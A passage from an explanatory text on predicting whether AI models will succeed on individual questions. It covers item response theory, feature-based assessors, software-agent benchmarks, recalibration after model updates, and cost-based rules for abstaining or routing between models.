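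Measuring how much a model's stated probability of success improves a well-trained assessor's predictions would be more useful than another comparison of self-prediction and cross-prediction. Even if self-prediction is less accurate, it could add information the assessor lacks, particularly on factual questions or when the prompt contains documents unlike any in the test records.

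## Assessors compared with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that explain test results in terms of the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question, or item. Exam boards have long used it for tests such as the SAT. In AI evaluation, the subject models are the test-takers and the instances are the items. Like the pooled predictor in the previous section, IRT learns from many models' results on the same questions, but it does not use the questions' text.

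### The one-parameter model

The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each model one number for its ability, θ (theta), and each item one number for its difficulty, β (beta):

P = σ(θ − β)

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 0, and an item has a difficulty of 2. Ability minus difficulty is −1 for the first model and −2 for the second, so their chances of success are 27% and 12%. On an easy item with a difficulty of −2, their chances are 95% and 88%.

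Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each item. They look for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so they also have to fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to 0. If every model answered an item correctly, a lower difficulty always fits better, so researchers either drop the item or add an assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

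Much of IRT's appeal is that it works even when the table has gaps. A model with an ability of 1 would score 27% on a test of items with difficulty 2 and 73% on a test of items with difficulty 0, but IRT would estimate its ability at about 1 from either test.

Some versions of IRT add a discrimination parameter a for each item, as in σ(a(θ − β)), so that success can depend more sharply on ability for some items than for others. Multidimensional IRT gives each AI model several abilities and lets items differ in how much they draw on each one. *Beyond Scores* (2026), for example, estimates separate abilities for areas of knowledge and kinds of thinking.

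All these versions are limited as predictors because they estimate an item's difficulty from models' answers to it, so they have no estimate for a question that no model has tried. *100 instances is all you need* gives this as the main difference between IRT and assessors. To estimate the difficulty of a user's new question, someone would have to run several models on it and grade their answers, which requires knowing the correct answer.

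### How IRT becomes an assessor

The solution is to calculate difficulty from the features of the question. Psychologists have had a model of this kind since 1973, when Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model. He wanted to explain an item's difficulty by the mental operations it requires, so he wrote it as a weighted sum:

β = η₁x₁ + … + ηₙxₙ

Each x records how often the item requires one operation, and each η (eta) is the difficulty that the operation adds. Suppose every carried digit adds 0.5 to the difficulty of a sum, and every negative number adds 1. A sum with two carried digits and one negative number has a difficulty of 2, so a model with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance of solving it. This calculation doesn't require testing any model on that sum.

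Putting this difficulty into the one-parameter formula gives

P = σ(θ − η₁x₁ − … − ηₙxₙ)

The linear logistic test model is a logistic regression. For a single subject model, θ is the constant b in the formula from the first section, and the feature weights are the η's with their signs reversed. To cover several models, one adds a feature for each that is 1 if that model took the test and 0 otherwise. The weight on this feature is the model's ability. The linear logistic test model is therefore the same as a generic assessor that uses logistic regression on model identifiers and question features.

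The two traditions differ mainly in how they choose the features. Fischer's method needs a theory of how people solve the items, and many applications in psychology failed because researchers lacked a good enough one. An assessor can use any feature that improves its predictions, including the thousands of uninterpretable numbers in an embedding.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, used embeddings in this way on results from 172 language models and 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. They first fitted ordinary one-parameter IRT, which predicted a hidden random 20% of the results with an AUROC of 0.83. Then, instead of fitting each question's difficulty separately, they calculated it as a linear function of the question's embedding, which contained 4,096 numbers from Llama-3-8B. The predictions were about as good, on both training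 and test questions, so a new question could be added without running many models on it.

In another test, they estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others. The average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for predicting the model's average score every time. But AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, and for any one model, IRT ranks them from easiest to hardest whatever the model's ability. The 0.78 therefore mostly measures how well questions that are hard for other models predict what this model will get wrong.

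### What a single ability cannot express

The one-parameter formula gives the stronger model a higher predicted chance of success on every item and ranks the items in the same order for every model. Calculating an item's difficulty from its features changes neither result, as long as all the models share the same feature weights.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of law and arithmetic questions, and model A is better at law and model B at arithmetic. The table compares their real success rates with those predicted by the best-fitting one-parameter item response model.

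| | A, actual | B, actual | A, fitted | B, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Arithmetic | 50% | 80% | 62% | 68% |

B has the higher average, so the fitted model predicts that B will do better on law too, although A is 20 points better there. An assessor can fit the actual figures exactly if it gives each model its own weight for arithmetic. Separate specific assessors do this automatically, and a random forest can do it if it takes the model's identifier as an input.

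Real models do have different strengths. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) gave 11 AI agents four attempts at each of 250 software security repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Claude solved 33 problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. Claude may have missed some of those 17 through bad luck, since an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt fails all four 24% of the time. But GPT-6 Astra was the best of the 11 agents in three of the ten classes of weakness, including cryptography, which suggests that part of the difference is real.

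*JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single ability can't describe a model's performance even within one benchmark, partly because weaker models often solve questions that stronger ones miss. This is poor evidence, because one-parameter IRT, which gives each model a single ability, predicts the same thing. In the example with abilities of 1 and 0, the stronger model fails 73% of the items with difficulty 2. If the two models' results are independent, it also fails 73% of the items that the weaker model solves.

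Their other argument is stronger. They fitted IRT to results from 112 models, with a discrimination parameter that could be negative. Many questions had a discrimination near or below zero, meaning that more able models were no more likely, or were less likely, to answer them correctly. Wrong answer keys and chance could explain some of these cases. Truong and colleagues found a moderate benefit from giving each model a separate ability for every dataset instead of a single ability, which raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests the single-ability assumption on planning problems and reports evidence for two distinct abilities.

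### What flexibility costs

Giving each model its own feature weights requires much more data. With 172 models and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, an assessor has about 4,300 weights to estimate if the models share feature weights and about 705,000 if they don't. With separate weights, it must also learn each model's weights from that model's results alone. Even a small increase in flexibility may not help. When Truong and colleagues added discrimination and guessing parameters for every question, predictions did not improve, which they attribute to having too few models.

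Flexible assessors are also harder to interpret. One-parameter IRT puts models and questions on a common scale, so a model with an ability of 2 has an even chance of answering a question with a difficulty of 2 correctly. A random forest gives a probability for each pair of model and question but no such scale. But Krsteski and Meyer point out that a fitted IRT difficulty can include the effects of an impossible task, an overly strict grader or a question that models have memorised, as well as the difficulty of the work.

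Yao and colleagues' own method is a compromise. It represents each model by a list of numbers m and each question by a list of the same length, q, which a small neural network computes from the question's embedding. The predicted probability is

P = σ( (m · q)/‖q‖ − ‖q‖ )

The length of q, written ‖q‖, acts as the question's difficulty. Its direction represents what the question requires, and the first term measures the model's ability in that direction. One model can therefore rank above another on law but below it on arithmetic, even though the method applies what it has learned about the questions to both models.

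On questions from ten benchmarks, this method predicted right and wrong answers more accurately than five baselines, even with lists of only 16 numbers, but the gain was modest. Predicting the most common result for each benchmark was right 71.1% of the time, the best earlier method 74.1%, and the new method 74.7% on ten of the models. None of the baselines combined a single ability with a difficulty predicted from the text, so the comparison does not show how much the extra abilities contribute.

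Once the question lists are fixed, adding a model is again a logistic regression, with m as the weights. Using only 5% of a new model's training results gave 73.9% accuracy, less than one percentage point below the accuracy from training on all the models together.

The directions are also partly interpretable. Yao and colleagues built an arithmetic direction from three sets of mathematics questions. Other questions close to it included one from a virology test that asks for the prevalence of a disease and requires only division.

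### Predicting which software problems an agent will solve

Predicting success before a run saves more when the run is long. A typical evaluation of one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, according to Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*. They extended IRT to agents that work on code, each of which consists of a language model and a scaffold (their word for the harness that gives it tools and instructions). Their formula splits the agent's ability in two:

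P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

Leaderboards rarely test the same combination of model and scaffold, but they often have models or scaffolds in common. The split therefore let the researchers put four benchmarks on one scale: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (which tests work in a computer terminal) and GSO (in which the agent has to make a program run faster).

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ability of 2.61 and the Claude Code scaffold had −0.71, for a total of 1.9. The average difficulty was 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO, so the predicted chance of success on a problem of average difficulty was 82% for SWE-bench Pro and 27% for GSO. The data contained no results for Claude Code on either benchmark.

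The scaffold estimates are much less reliable than the model estimates, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. The evidence for adding the two abilities is also weak. On held-out results from SWE-bench Verified, the sum had an AUROC of 0.939, while the larger ability alone and the smaller ability alone each had 0.937. Ge and colleagues warn that separating model ability from scaffold ability may stop working as companies train models for particular scaffolds.

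To predict the difficulty of a new problem, the researchers used an embedding of the problem and its reference solution, along with 15 ratings from two language models. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the problem's description, tests and solution, for instance on whether the description hints at the fix and whether the tests cover unusual cases. GPT-5.4 explored the code repository without attempting the problem, and rated its size, the complexity of its programming languages and how widely the fix was likely to be spread across files.

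They first fitted ordinary IRT to get a difficulty for each training problem, then fitted a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to predict these difficulties from the features. The table gives AUROC on new problems as the ratings draw on more sources. The last row is a comparison in which only missing results are predicted, using other agents' results on the same problem.

| Information about the problem | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
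|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent's average) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Also the repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Also the tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Also the solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Other agents' results | 0.939 | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.925 |

The first row is well above 0.5 only because the agents differ in strength, which is the pooling effect described earlier. The features clearly improve on this on three benchmarks. On GSO, nearly all the improvement comes from the reference solution. Embeddings predicted slightly better than the ratings on SWE-bench Pro and slightly worse on the other three. Combining the two gave at most a small improvement.

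The relevant row depends on who is making the prediction. A benchmark designer has the tests and a reference solution, so the fifth row applies. A user who wants a bug fixed has only the description and the repository, so AUROC is between 0.71 and 0.80, and part of that comes from knowing how strong the agent is.

Ge and colleagues compare their feature-based predictions with an "oracle", an IRT model fitted to all the results, including those it then predicts. On GSO, the oracle had an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with 0.774 for the feature-based predictions. IRT reached only 0.81 on GSO results it had not seen, so the features came much closer to a realistic limit than the oracle suggests. On the other three benchmarks, results from other agents were far more informative than any description of the problem.

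The researchers also predicted results for new agents, each combining a model and a scaffold that had appeared only separately in the training data. AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A baseline that predicted each problem's average success rate for every agent reached 0.852 and 0.839. The method cannot make predictions for a completely new model or scaffold, because it has no ability estimate for it.

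Success on entirely new benchmarks was much harder to predict. When the researchers held out SWE-bench Pro, predictions from the ratings had an AUROC of 0.696 and those from the embeddings 0.667, compared with 0.571 for the model's average success rate. For GSO, the figures were 0.743, 0.724 and 0.637. The ratings carried over to new benchmarks better than the embeddings did, as with demand ratings for ordinary questions.

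Predicting difficulties in a separate step can also make the probabilities overconfident, which AUROC would not reveal. Suppose an agent's ability exceeds a problem's predicted difficulty by 2, so its predicted success rate is 88%. If the true difficulties of such problems vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1.5, the agent will solve only about 81% of them. Recalibrating the probabilities can correct this, as can fitting the feature weights directly to successes and failures. Ge and colleagues also tried the direct fit, which ranked the results about as well as the two-step method.

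### How well can anyone rank problems by difficulty?

Krsteski and Meyer argue that AUROC is the wrong measure for this purpose, because pooling results from agents of different strength inflates it. They estimated every problem's difficulty from the agents' results on it, so the AUROC of 0.937 given earlier for their IRT model measures how well the model fits those results, not how well it predicts results on new problems.

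They instead measured how well a predictor ranks the problems within each benchmark by difficulty. Before any agent ran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about each problem, and smaller open models then processed that text. At each word, the researchers calculated the entropy of the smaller model's prediction for the next word, which is low when one continuation is very likely and high when many are plausible. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted difficulty and the difficulty estimated from agents' results.

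| Features | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem's description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, from one reader | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features, with five readers | 0.399 | 0.225 |

These correlations are low. In a comparison of regression methods, linear regression correctly ordered 68% of pairs of problems from familiar benchmarks and 60% of pairs from new ones. Guessing would get 50%. A random forest, which is more flexible, did slightly better on familiar benchmarks but much worse on new ones (55%).

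The results are not directly comparable with those of Ge and colleagues, which seem much better, because the two papers measure different things. An AUROC of 0.84 calculated across many agents can occur even when problems are ranked fairly poorly. Krsteski and Meyer's 17 benchmarks also range from web browsing to mathematics, and their features do not include ratings of a reference solution. Reporting AUROC separately for each agent would make the two comparable and show users of one agent how much the features help.

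The embedding result also fits poorly with Truong and colleagues' finding that embeddings could replace measured difficulties. One possible reason is that Krsteski and Meyer compressed a fairly small embedding of Claude's reasoning, and a stronger embedding of the problem itself might do better. Another is that Truong and colleagues' datasets combined easy and hard kinds of question, which an embedding can tell apart more easily than two problems of the same kind.

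Even a weak forecast may be worth having because it takes little compute. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 problems takes about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run ten agents on each one. A large gap between predicted and measured difficulty can also reveal a faulty problem. Agents solved one SWE-bench problem only 9% of the time, far less often than predicted from its features, and OpenAI had found in an audit that the problem's description left out necessary information. Agents solved another problem more often than predicted, and OpenAI had discussed that one as a case of memorisation in the same audit. Two examples are too few to tell how often such gaps would mislead a designer.

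### When to use each approach

IRT is the better choice when other models have already answered the questions, because their results usually predict a new model's success much better than anything in the questions' text. IRT is also well suited to measuring a model with as few questions as possible, because estimating a single ability takes few results. In adaptive testing, the evaluator estimates the model's ability after each answer, then chooses a question with a predicted chance of success close to 50%, because its result is the least certain. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this took 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to measure ability equally reliably. They later added adaptive testing to HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks from Stanford.

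For a question that no model has answered, the predictor has to use the question's features. If there are many models and only a few hundred results for each, a sensible starting point is to fit one ability per model and share the feature weights across models, since every result then helps to estimate the same weights. This approach also gives benchmark designers a difficulty for each draft question that does not depend on which model is tested.

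A specific assessor is worth building when one subject model has thousands of results, or when its weaknesses differ from those of other models. IRT with a single ability score per model is useless for choosing between models, however well it predicts success, because it ranks the same model first on every input. Routers based on IRT therefore use several abilities per model.

The simplest intermediate approach is to fit the shared-weight model first and then let a few feature weights, such as those for arithmetic or length, vary by model. If this does not lower the Brier score on held-out questions, the records contain too little evidence of individual models' strengths to justify a more flexible assessor.

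## Applying a predictor to new models and new kinds of task

An assessor's training records soon go out of date because developers release new models and people find new uses for old ones. The cases a user needs forecasts for can differ from these records in four ways, and researchers test an assessor on each by keeping a different part of the records out of training.

| Change | Kept out of training | Tested on |
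|---|---|---|
| New model, familiar tasks | All results of some models | Those models, on new questions from the same benchmarks |
| Familiar model, new tasks | All questions from some benchmarks | Those benchmarks, with the same models |
| New model and new tasks | Both | The held-out models on the held-out benchmarks |
| Same model, changed settings | All results under one version, prompt, set of tools or level of reasoning effort | That setting, on new questions |

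Picking the held-out models at random makes the test too easy, because their close relatives stay in the training data. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. Its targets are the ten most recently released of 39 model configurations, and it removes earlier configurations from the same group as a target, which leaves 25 to 27 for training.

Some new tasks are less familiar than others, so Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026), in *SeLMRoute*, test a predictor separately on unfamiliar datasets and unfamiliar domains. Predictions can transfer quite well between closely related benchmarks. In *Beyond Scores*, abilities measured on one mathematics benchmark predicted 41 models' results on another with average AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* concludes that a model's good results on some tasks in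 a domain are little help in predicting its results on others in the same domain.

Researchers tested these combinations long before language models. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) predicted the error rates of classifiers on unseen datasets, of unseen algorithms, and of unseen algorithms on unseen datasets. Its worst predictions were for a dataset that was probably harder than any used to build the predictor.

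### Describing a model by its results on reference questions

A generic assessor needs a description of any new model, but developers often keep parameter counts and training data secret. *100 instances is all you need* instead describes a model by its results on a small, fixed set of reference questions:

p = h(f(x), z₁, …, z₁₀₀)

Here f(x) stands for the features of the new question, each z is 1 if the model answered that reference question correctly and 0 if not, and h is the trained classifier. Training uses the full results of earlier models. To make predictions for a new model, someone only has to run that model on the 100 reference questions and grade its answers.

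The features of the new question can include its similarity to each reference question. The classifier can then learn, for example, that a model which failed a reference question about percentages is likely to fail similar questions. A plain logistic regression cannot learn this, because it ranks questions in the same order for every model. The researchers therefore added features that multiply each similarity by the model's result on that reference question. They also tried XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost can find such combinations without the added features.

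### The "100 instances" study

The researchers used two collections of test results. HELM-Lite, from Stanford, supplied results for 30 models on 4,285 questions. They built the other, KindsOfReasoning, by combining 22 existing datasets, which contain 37,529 questions in total, and running 14 OpenAI models on them, from text-ada-001 to a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

The new models were chosen to be as different as possible from the old ones. On HELM-Lite, the assessor was trained on 18 models, and four more were used to choose its settings. It was then tested on eight models from Anthropic and Meta, and neither company had a model in the other two groups. On KindsOfReasoning, the test models were the four versions of GPT-4, and all the training models came from the weaker GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations.

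On familiar tasks, the generic assessor was only slightly worse than a specific assessor trained for each test model, although it needed the new model's results on only 100 questions. The specific assessor for KindsOfReasoning needed results on about 26,000. The generic assessor also almost always matched or beat two simpler predictors, one that used only the new model's 100 results and one that treated all the earlier models as if they were a single model.

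Using more than about 100 reference questions brought no further improvement. Choosing the questions at random worked as well as six designed methods, such as grouping similar questions and taking the most typical one from each group. Knowing that a new model is strong overall doesn't improve the ranking of its questions, so the reference results have to indicate which earlier models it resembles. Perhaps almost any 100 varied questions can do that.

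The results were weak and inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers ran seven tests, each of which left out a group of datasets, such as those on arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. At least one of the simpler predictors beat the generic assessor in four of these tests. When arithmetic was left out, a version with randomly chosen reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4. Even specific assessors, which had thousands of the model's own results, did poorly in some tests. *PredictaBoard*, which also tests assessors on a new distribution, uses the same kind of embedding.

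The researchers took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict, which seems too strong, since demand ratings later reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on new benchmarks. The procedure also favoured assessors that fit the familiar tasks too closely, because the researchers chose the features and classifier using validation questions from those same tasks. They suggest taking the validation questions from different tasks instead.

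### Later ways to represent a model

Other methods also test a new model on a few questions but use the results differently. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) groups validation prompts into clusters and describes each model by its accuracy on each cluster. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of IRT to estimate 20 abilities for each new model from its answers to 200 questions, and predicts a question's demands on those abilities from its text.

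Yan and colleagues found that the choice of questions mattered a great deal. Their router scored 0.27 with randomly chosen questions and 0.39 with questions chosen to estimate all 20 abilities, on a measure that mostly rewards accuracy but subtracts for cost and delay. Choosing questions by difficulty alone gave a score of 0.24, no better than choosing at random. This differs from the 2024 result, perhaps because 20 abilities are hard to estimate if few of the questions depend on some of them. The two studies also used different measures, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

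They also tested the method on models released after the router's training data ended. In a simulated pool of six models, new releases gradually replaced the weakest ones, and the router's score rose without retraining. This shows that the router could use new models, but its score would probably also have risen if it had learned only which new models were strongest overall.

A learned model embedding is a list of numbers that represents a model, as a text embedding represents a question. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the early method EmbedLLM learns these lists together with the rest of the predictor, so it needs retraining whenever a model is added. *ABLE* (2026) computes each model's list independently, so adding a model doesn't change the other lists. Its router reached 67.6% accuracy on EmbedLLM's data, slightly higher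 than EmbedLLM's own accuracy.

A router can also use written descriptions of models, which require no test results. The one in *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reads a short text about each model. The paper replaced the three models its router chose most often, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with three the router had not trained on, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Average performance was 54.0%, compared with 59.3% with the original models. Measured against a router retrained on the new models, which is a fairer comparison, the loss from not retraining would be about 6.6 percentage points.

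A shared correctness predictor can sometimes work on a new model without a description of it. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on eight models' results and tested it on two others. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own results. For Qwen3-32B, the two were almost equal (0.877 and 0.876). However, the shared predictor also read each model's answer and could partly judge the answer itself, so these figures don't measure how well a predictor that reads only the question would do.

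The same predictor transferred less well to a new dataset. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 answers, cut the error to 0.031.

A predictor can also take a setting as an input. *R2-Router* (2026) predicts the quality of a model's answer at 16 length limits, so a user can change the limit without retraining. With five unseen models added to a pool of six, it scored 0.623 on a summary of quality at different costs, compared with 0.590 for a version that made a single prediction per model. Prompts, tools and new versions are harder to treat this way because they don't lie on a scale.

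### Why predictions carry over poorly

An assessor may do poorly on a new benchmark partly because it has learned mainly which benchmark a question comes from. For each new question, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, looked up the 100 training questions with the closest embeddings. On two large collections, more than 95% of these neighbours came from the same benchmark as the new question. Predicting from the neighbours therefore amounts to looking up the benchmark's average, which works well only for benchmarks in the training data.

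When Torti and colleagues left a question's benchmark out of training, about 80% of the question's nearest neighbours by text embedding came from a single other benchmark, usually not the one whose results would have been most useful. On one collection, choosing a model from the neighbours' results scored 0.6615 (correctness minus a penalty for cost), no better than always using the best single model (0.6618). Finding neighbours with a small language model's activations instead of text embeddings raised the score to 0.7007. The activations more often matched questions that call for the same form of answer, which explains only part of the improvement.

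Another reason is that models improve unevenly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every pair, the new version failed at least 8% of the HumanEval programming problems that the old one had solved. On a factual question, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The old version's confidence was not enough to identify such failures, especially on harder tasks. An assessor trained on the old version's results would have no basis for predicting many of them.

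The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% under one prompt but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Under the first prompt, the correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, so the newer model may mostly have been using the scale differently. An assessor that predicts exact agreement would still be wrong more often, by about 20 percentage points, if it ignored the change.

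Even the examples in a prompt can affect whether a model succeeds. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) tried 1,000 random sets of worked examples for each question. Between 96% and 99% of the sets led to success on the easiest questions, and fewer than 10% did on the hardest. For questions in between, a model can succeed with one set and fail with another, so an assessor needs the whole prompt as input.

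A shortage of hard questions makes it more difficult to predict whether stronger models will succeed. In four of the five collections that Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Routing Plateau*, only 9% to 16% of questions were so hard that about a third of the models or fewer answered them correctly. If a new model answers 98 out of 100 reference questions correctly, its two failures are far too few to reveal its weaknesses.

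Extrapolating from weak models to strong ones is risky for the same reason. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that estimate a model's benchmark average from a few of its results. When trained on weaker models and tested on the strongest 30%, all but one of the methods did worse than averaging a model's results on a random sample of questions.

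Chance limits every forecast, but it probably isn't the main obstacle. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) used 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B at each of 64 graduate-level science questions. Predicting each attempt from the success rate of the other 255 gave an AUROC of 0.917. With so many attempts, that rate is close to the model's true chance of success, so no forecast made from the question alone could score much above 0.92 here. Assessors usually score far lower on similar questions. Chance affects familiar and unfamiliar tasks alike, so it cannot explain why predictions get worse on new ones.

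### When a better model breaks only the calibration

Suppose an assessor sorts 500 questions into five groups of 100, and its forecasts for the old model are exactly right. A new version of the model then does better in every group.

| Forecast | Old model's success rate | New model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% |
| 10% | 10% | 33% |

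The assessor is now underconfident, forecasting an average success rate of 50% when the new model answers 74% of the questions correctly. Its Brier score is 0.205, worse than the 0.193 from predicting the new average for every question. But it still ranks the questions as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.82 for both versions.

A user who runs the model only when the forecast is at least 60% would still accept just the top two groups. They would needlessly reject the next two, in which the new model answers 147 of 200 questions correctly.

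One added number can correct all five forecasts:

p′ = σ(ln(p / (1 − p)) + c)

The logarithm turns the old forecast p into a score, c shifts that score, and σ turns the result back into a probability. With c = 1.5, the corrected forecasts match the new success rates to within a percentage point, and the Brier score falls to 0.140. The user can now accept four groups at the same threshold, with 84% accuracy. An estimate of c from 100 graded reference questions would typically be within about 0.5 of the right value. The corrected forecast for the middle group would then be between 73% and 88%, which is much closer to 82% than the original 50% was.

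This works because the new model improved by a similar amount everywhere. If it had improved at arithmetic but not at law, a single shift would make the forecasts too high for law and too low for arithmetic, and the ranking would also get worse.

### Keeping an assessor up to date

These considerations suggest a routine for every change of version, prompt, tools or reasoning effort:

1. Run the updated system on graded reference questions from each important task, using exactly the settings that users will have. Keep these questions out of the assessor's training data.
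2. For each task, compare the average forecast with the observed success rate.
3. If the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, recalibrate them, separately for each task if the gaps differ.
4. Check AUROC within each task, and retrain the assessor if it has clearly dropped.

There is no obvious way to skip the first step. Sheng and Lu tested several signs that an update had made a previously correct answer wrong, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output probabilities. The sign that worked best depended on the task and the update.

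In the second step, small gaps may be due to chance. If the forecasts are right, the standard error of the observed success rate is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

For 100 questions with the mix of forecasts in the example, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The 24-point gap is therefore clear evidence of a change, but a 5-point gap would not be. Someone who checks 20 tasks should expect about one to be off by more than two standard errors even if nothing has changed.

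Estimating AUROC takes more data. With 80 successes and 20 failures, its standard error is roughly 0.05, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 is not a good reason to retrain. If the drop is larger, it makes sense to retrain on a few hundred new results first and check whether the ranking improves on other new results. If it doesn't, the assessor may need different features rather than more records.

The reference questions also need updating over time, because users' questions change even if the model does not. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles and scientific citations from different years. The most recent year's results always predicted the next year's better than any other single year's did. Adding recent questions, including harder ones as models improve, keeps the check relevant, and some old questions should stay so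 that model versions can be compared.

For the same reason, the results used to test a recalibrated assessor should be newer than those used to fit it. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) measured the effect for models that predict ad clicks. In one comparison, calibration errors measured on a random sample from the same period were 55% to 74% as large as those measured on the next day. The difference was smaller or absent for some models with a different start date, so one test on later data is not always enough.

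Results from everyday use can supplement the reference questions, but they are incomplete if the assessor filters which questions the model receives. In the example, an assessor that rejects every question it scores below 60% would never collect the results showing that the new model can answer most questions in the middle group. Running the model on a small random sample of the rejected questions and grading the answers would reveal the mistake.

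## Using the predictions to abstain or to choose a model

A user who has a probability of success for each question can decide whether a model should answer it and, if several models are available, which one should. The user makes both decisions by comparing the expected values of the options.

### When to abstain

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs 9 and abstaining is worth 0. If the probability of success is p, the expected value of answering is

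p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is positive only if p is above 0.9, so the model should answer those questions and abstain on the rest. C. K. Chow analysed rules of this kind for pattern-recognition systems in 1970. In general, if a correct answer gains g, an error costs ℓ, abstaining is worth a and running the model costs k, the model should answer when

p > (ℓ + a + k) / (g + ℓ)

The value of abstaining depends on what happens next. If a person takes over the question and the result is worth 0.3 after paying for their time, the threshold rises to 0.93. If a customer who gets no answer leaves, and losing them costs 1, the threshold falls to 0.8. The 1% threshold in the 2022 data-wrangling study would make sense if a wrong answer were no worse than no answer and running the model cost 1% of what a correct answer is worth.

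The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose an assessor sorts 1,000 questions into three groups, and two other assessors rank the groups in the same order but give them different probabilities.

| Questions | True success rate | Value per answer | Overconfident forecast | Underconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 97% | +0.7 | 99% | 89% |
| 300 | 88% | −0.2 | 96% | 75% |
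| 300 | 60% | −3.0 | 91% | 45% |

With accurate forecasts, the model answers only the first group, for a total value of 280. The overconfident assessor's forecasts are above 0.9 for every group, so the model answers everything and loses 680. The underconfident assessor's forecasts are all below 0.9, so the model never answers and the value is 0. All three assessors have the same AUROC. A user with graded results can avoid these errors by measuring the model's success rate at each forecast level and letting it answer only at levels where that rate exceeds 90%.

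A limit on the average error rate is a looser rule than a threshold based on costs. Luo and colleagues note that if confidence is perfectly calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among accepted answers below 20%. The rate is usually well below 20%, because most accepted answers have confidence above 0.8. In the example, a user who tolerates 10% errors could accept the first two groups, whose combined error rate is 6.9%. Accepting the second group would still lose 60, so a user who knows what errors cost should apply the cost-based threshold to each question.

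### Choosing between models

For several models, the usual rule is to pick the one with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the model's predicted chance of success, c is its cost, and λ (lambda) is the weight on cost. Suppose a large model has p = 0.92 and c = 1, and a small one has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1. Their scores are 0.92 − λ and 0.80 − 0.1λ, which are equal when λ = 0.12/0.9, or about 0.13. Below that the router picks the large model, and above it the small one. Put another way, the large model costs 0.9 more per question and gets 0.12 more questions right, so each extra correct answer costs 7.5 times as much as one run of the large model.

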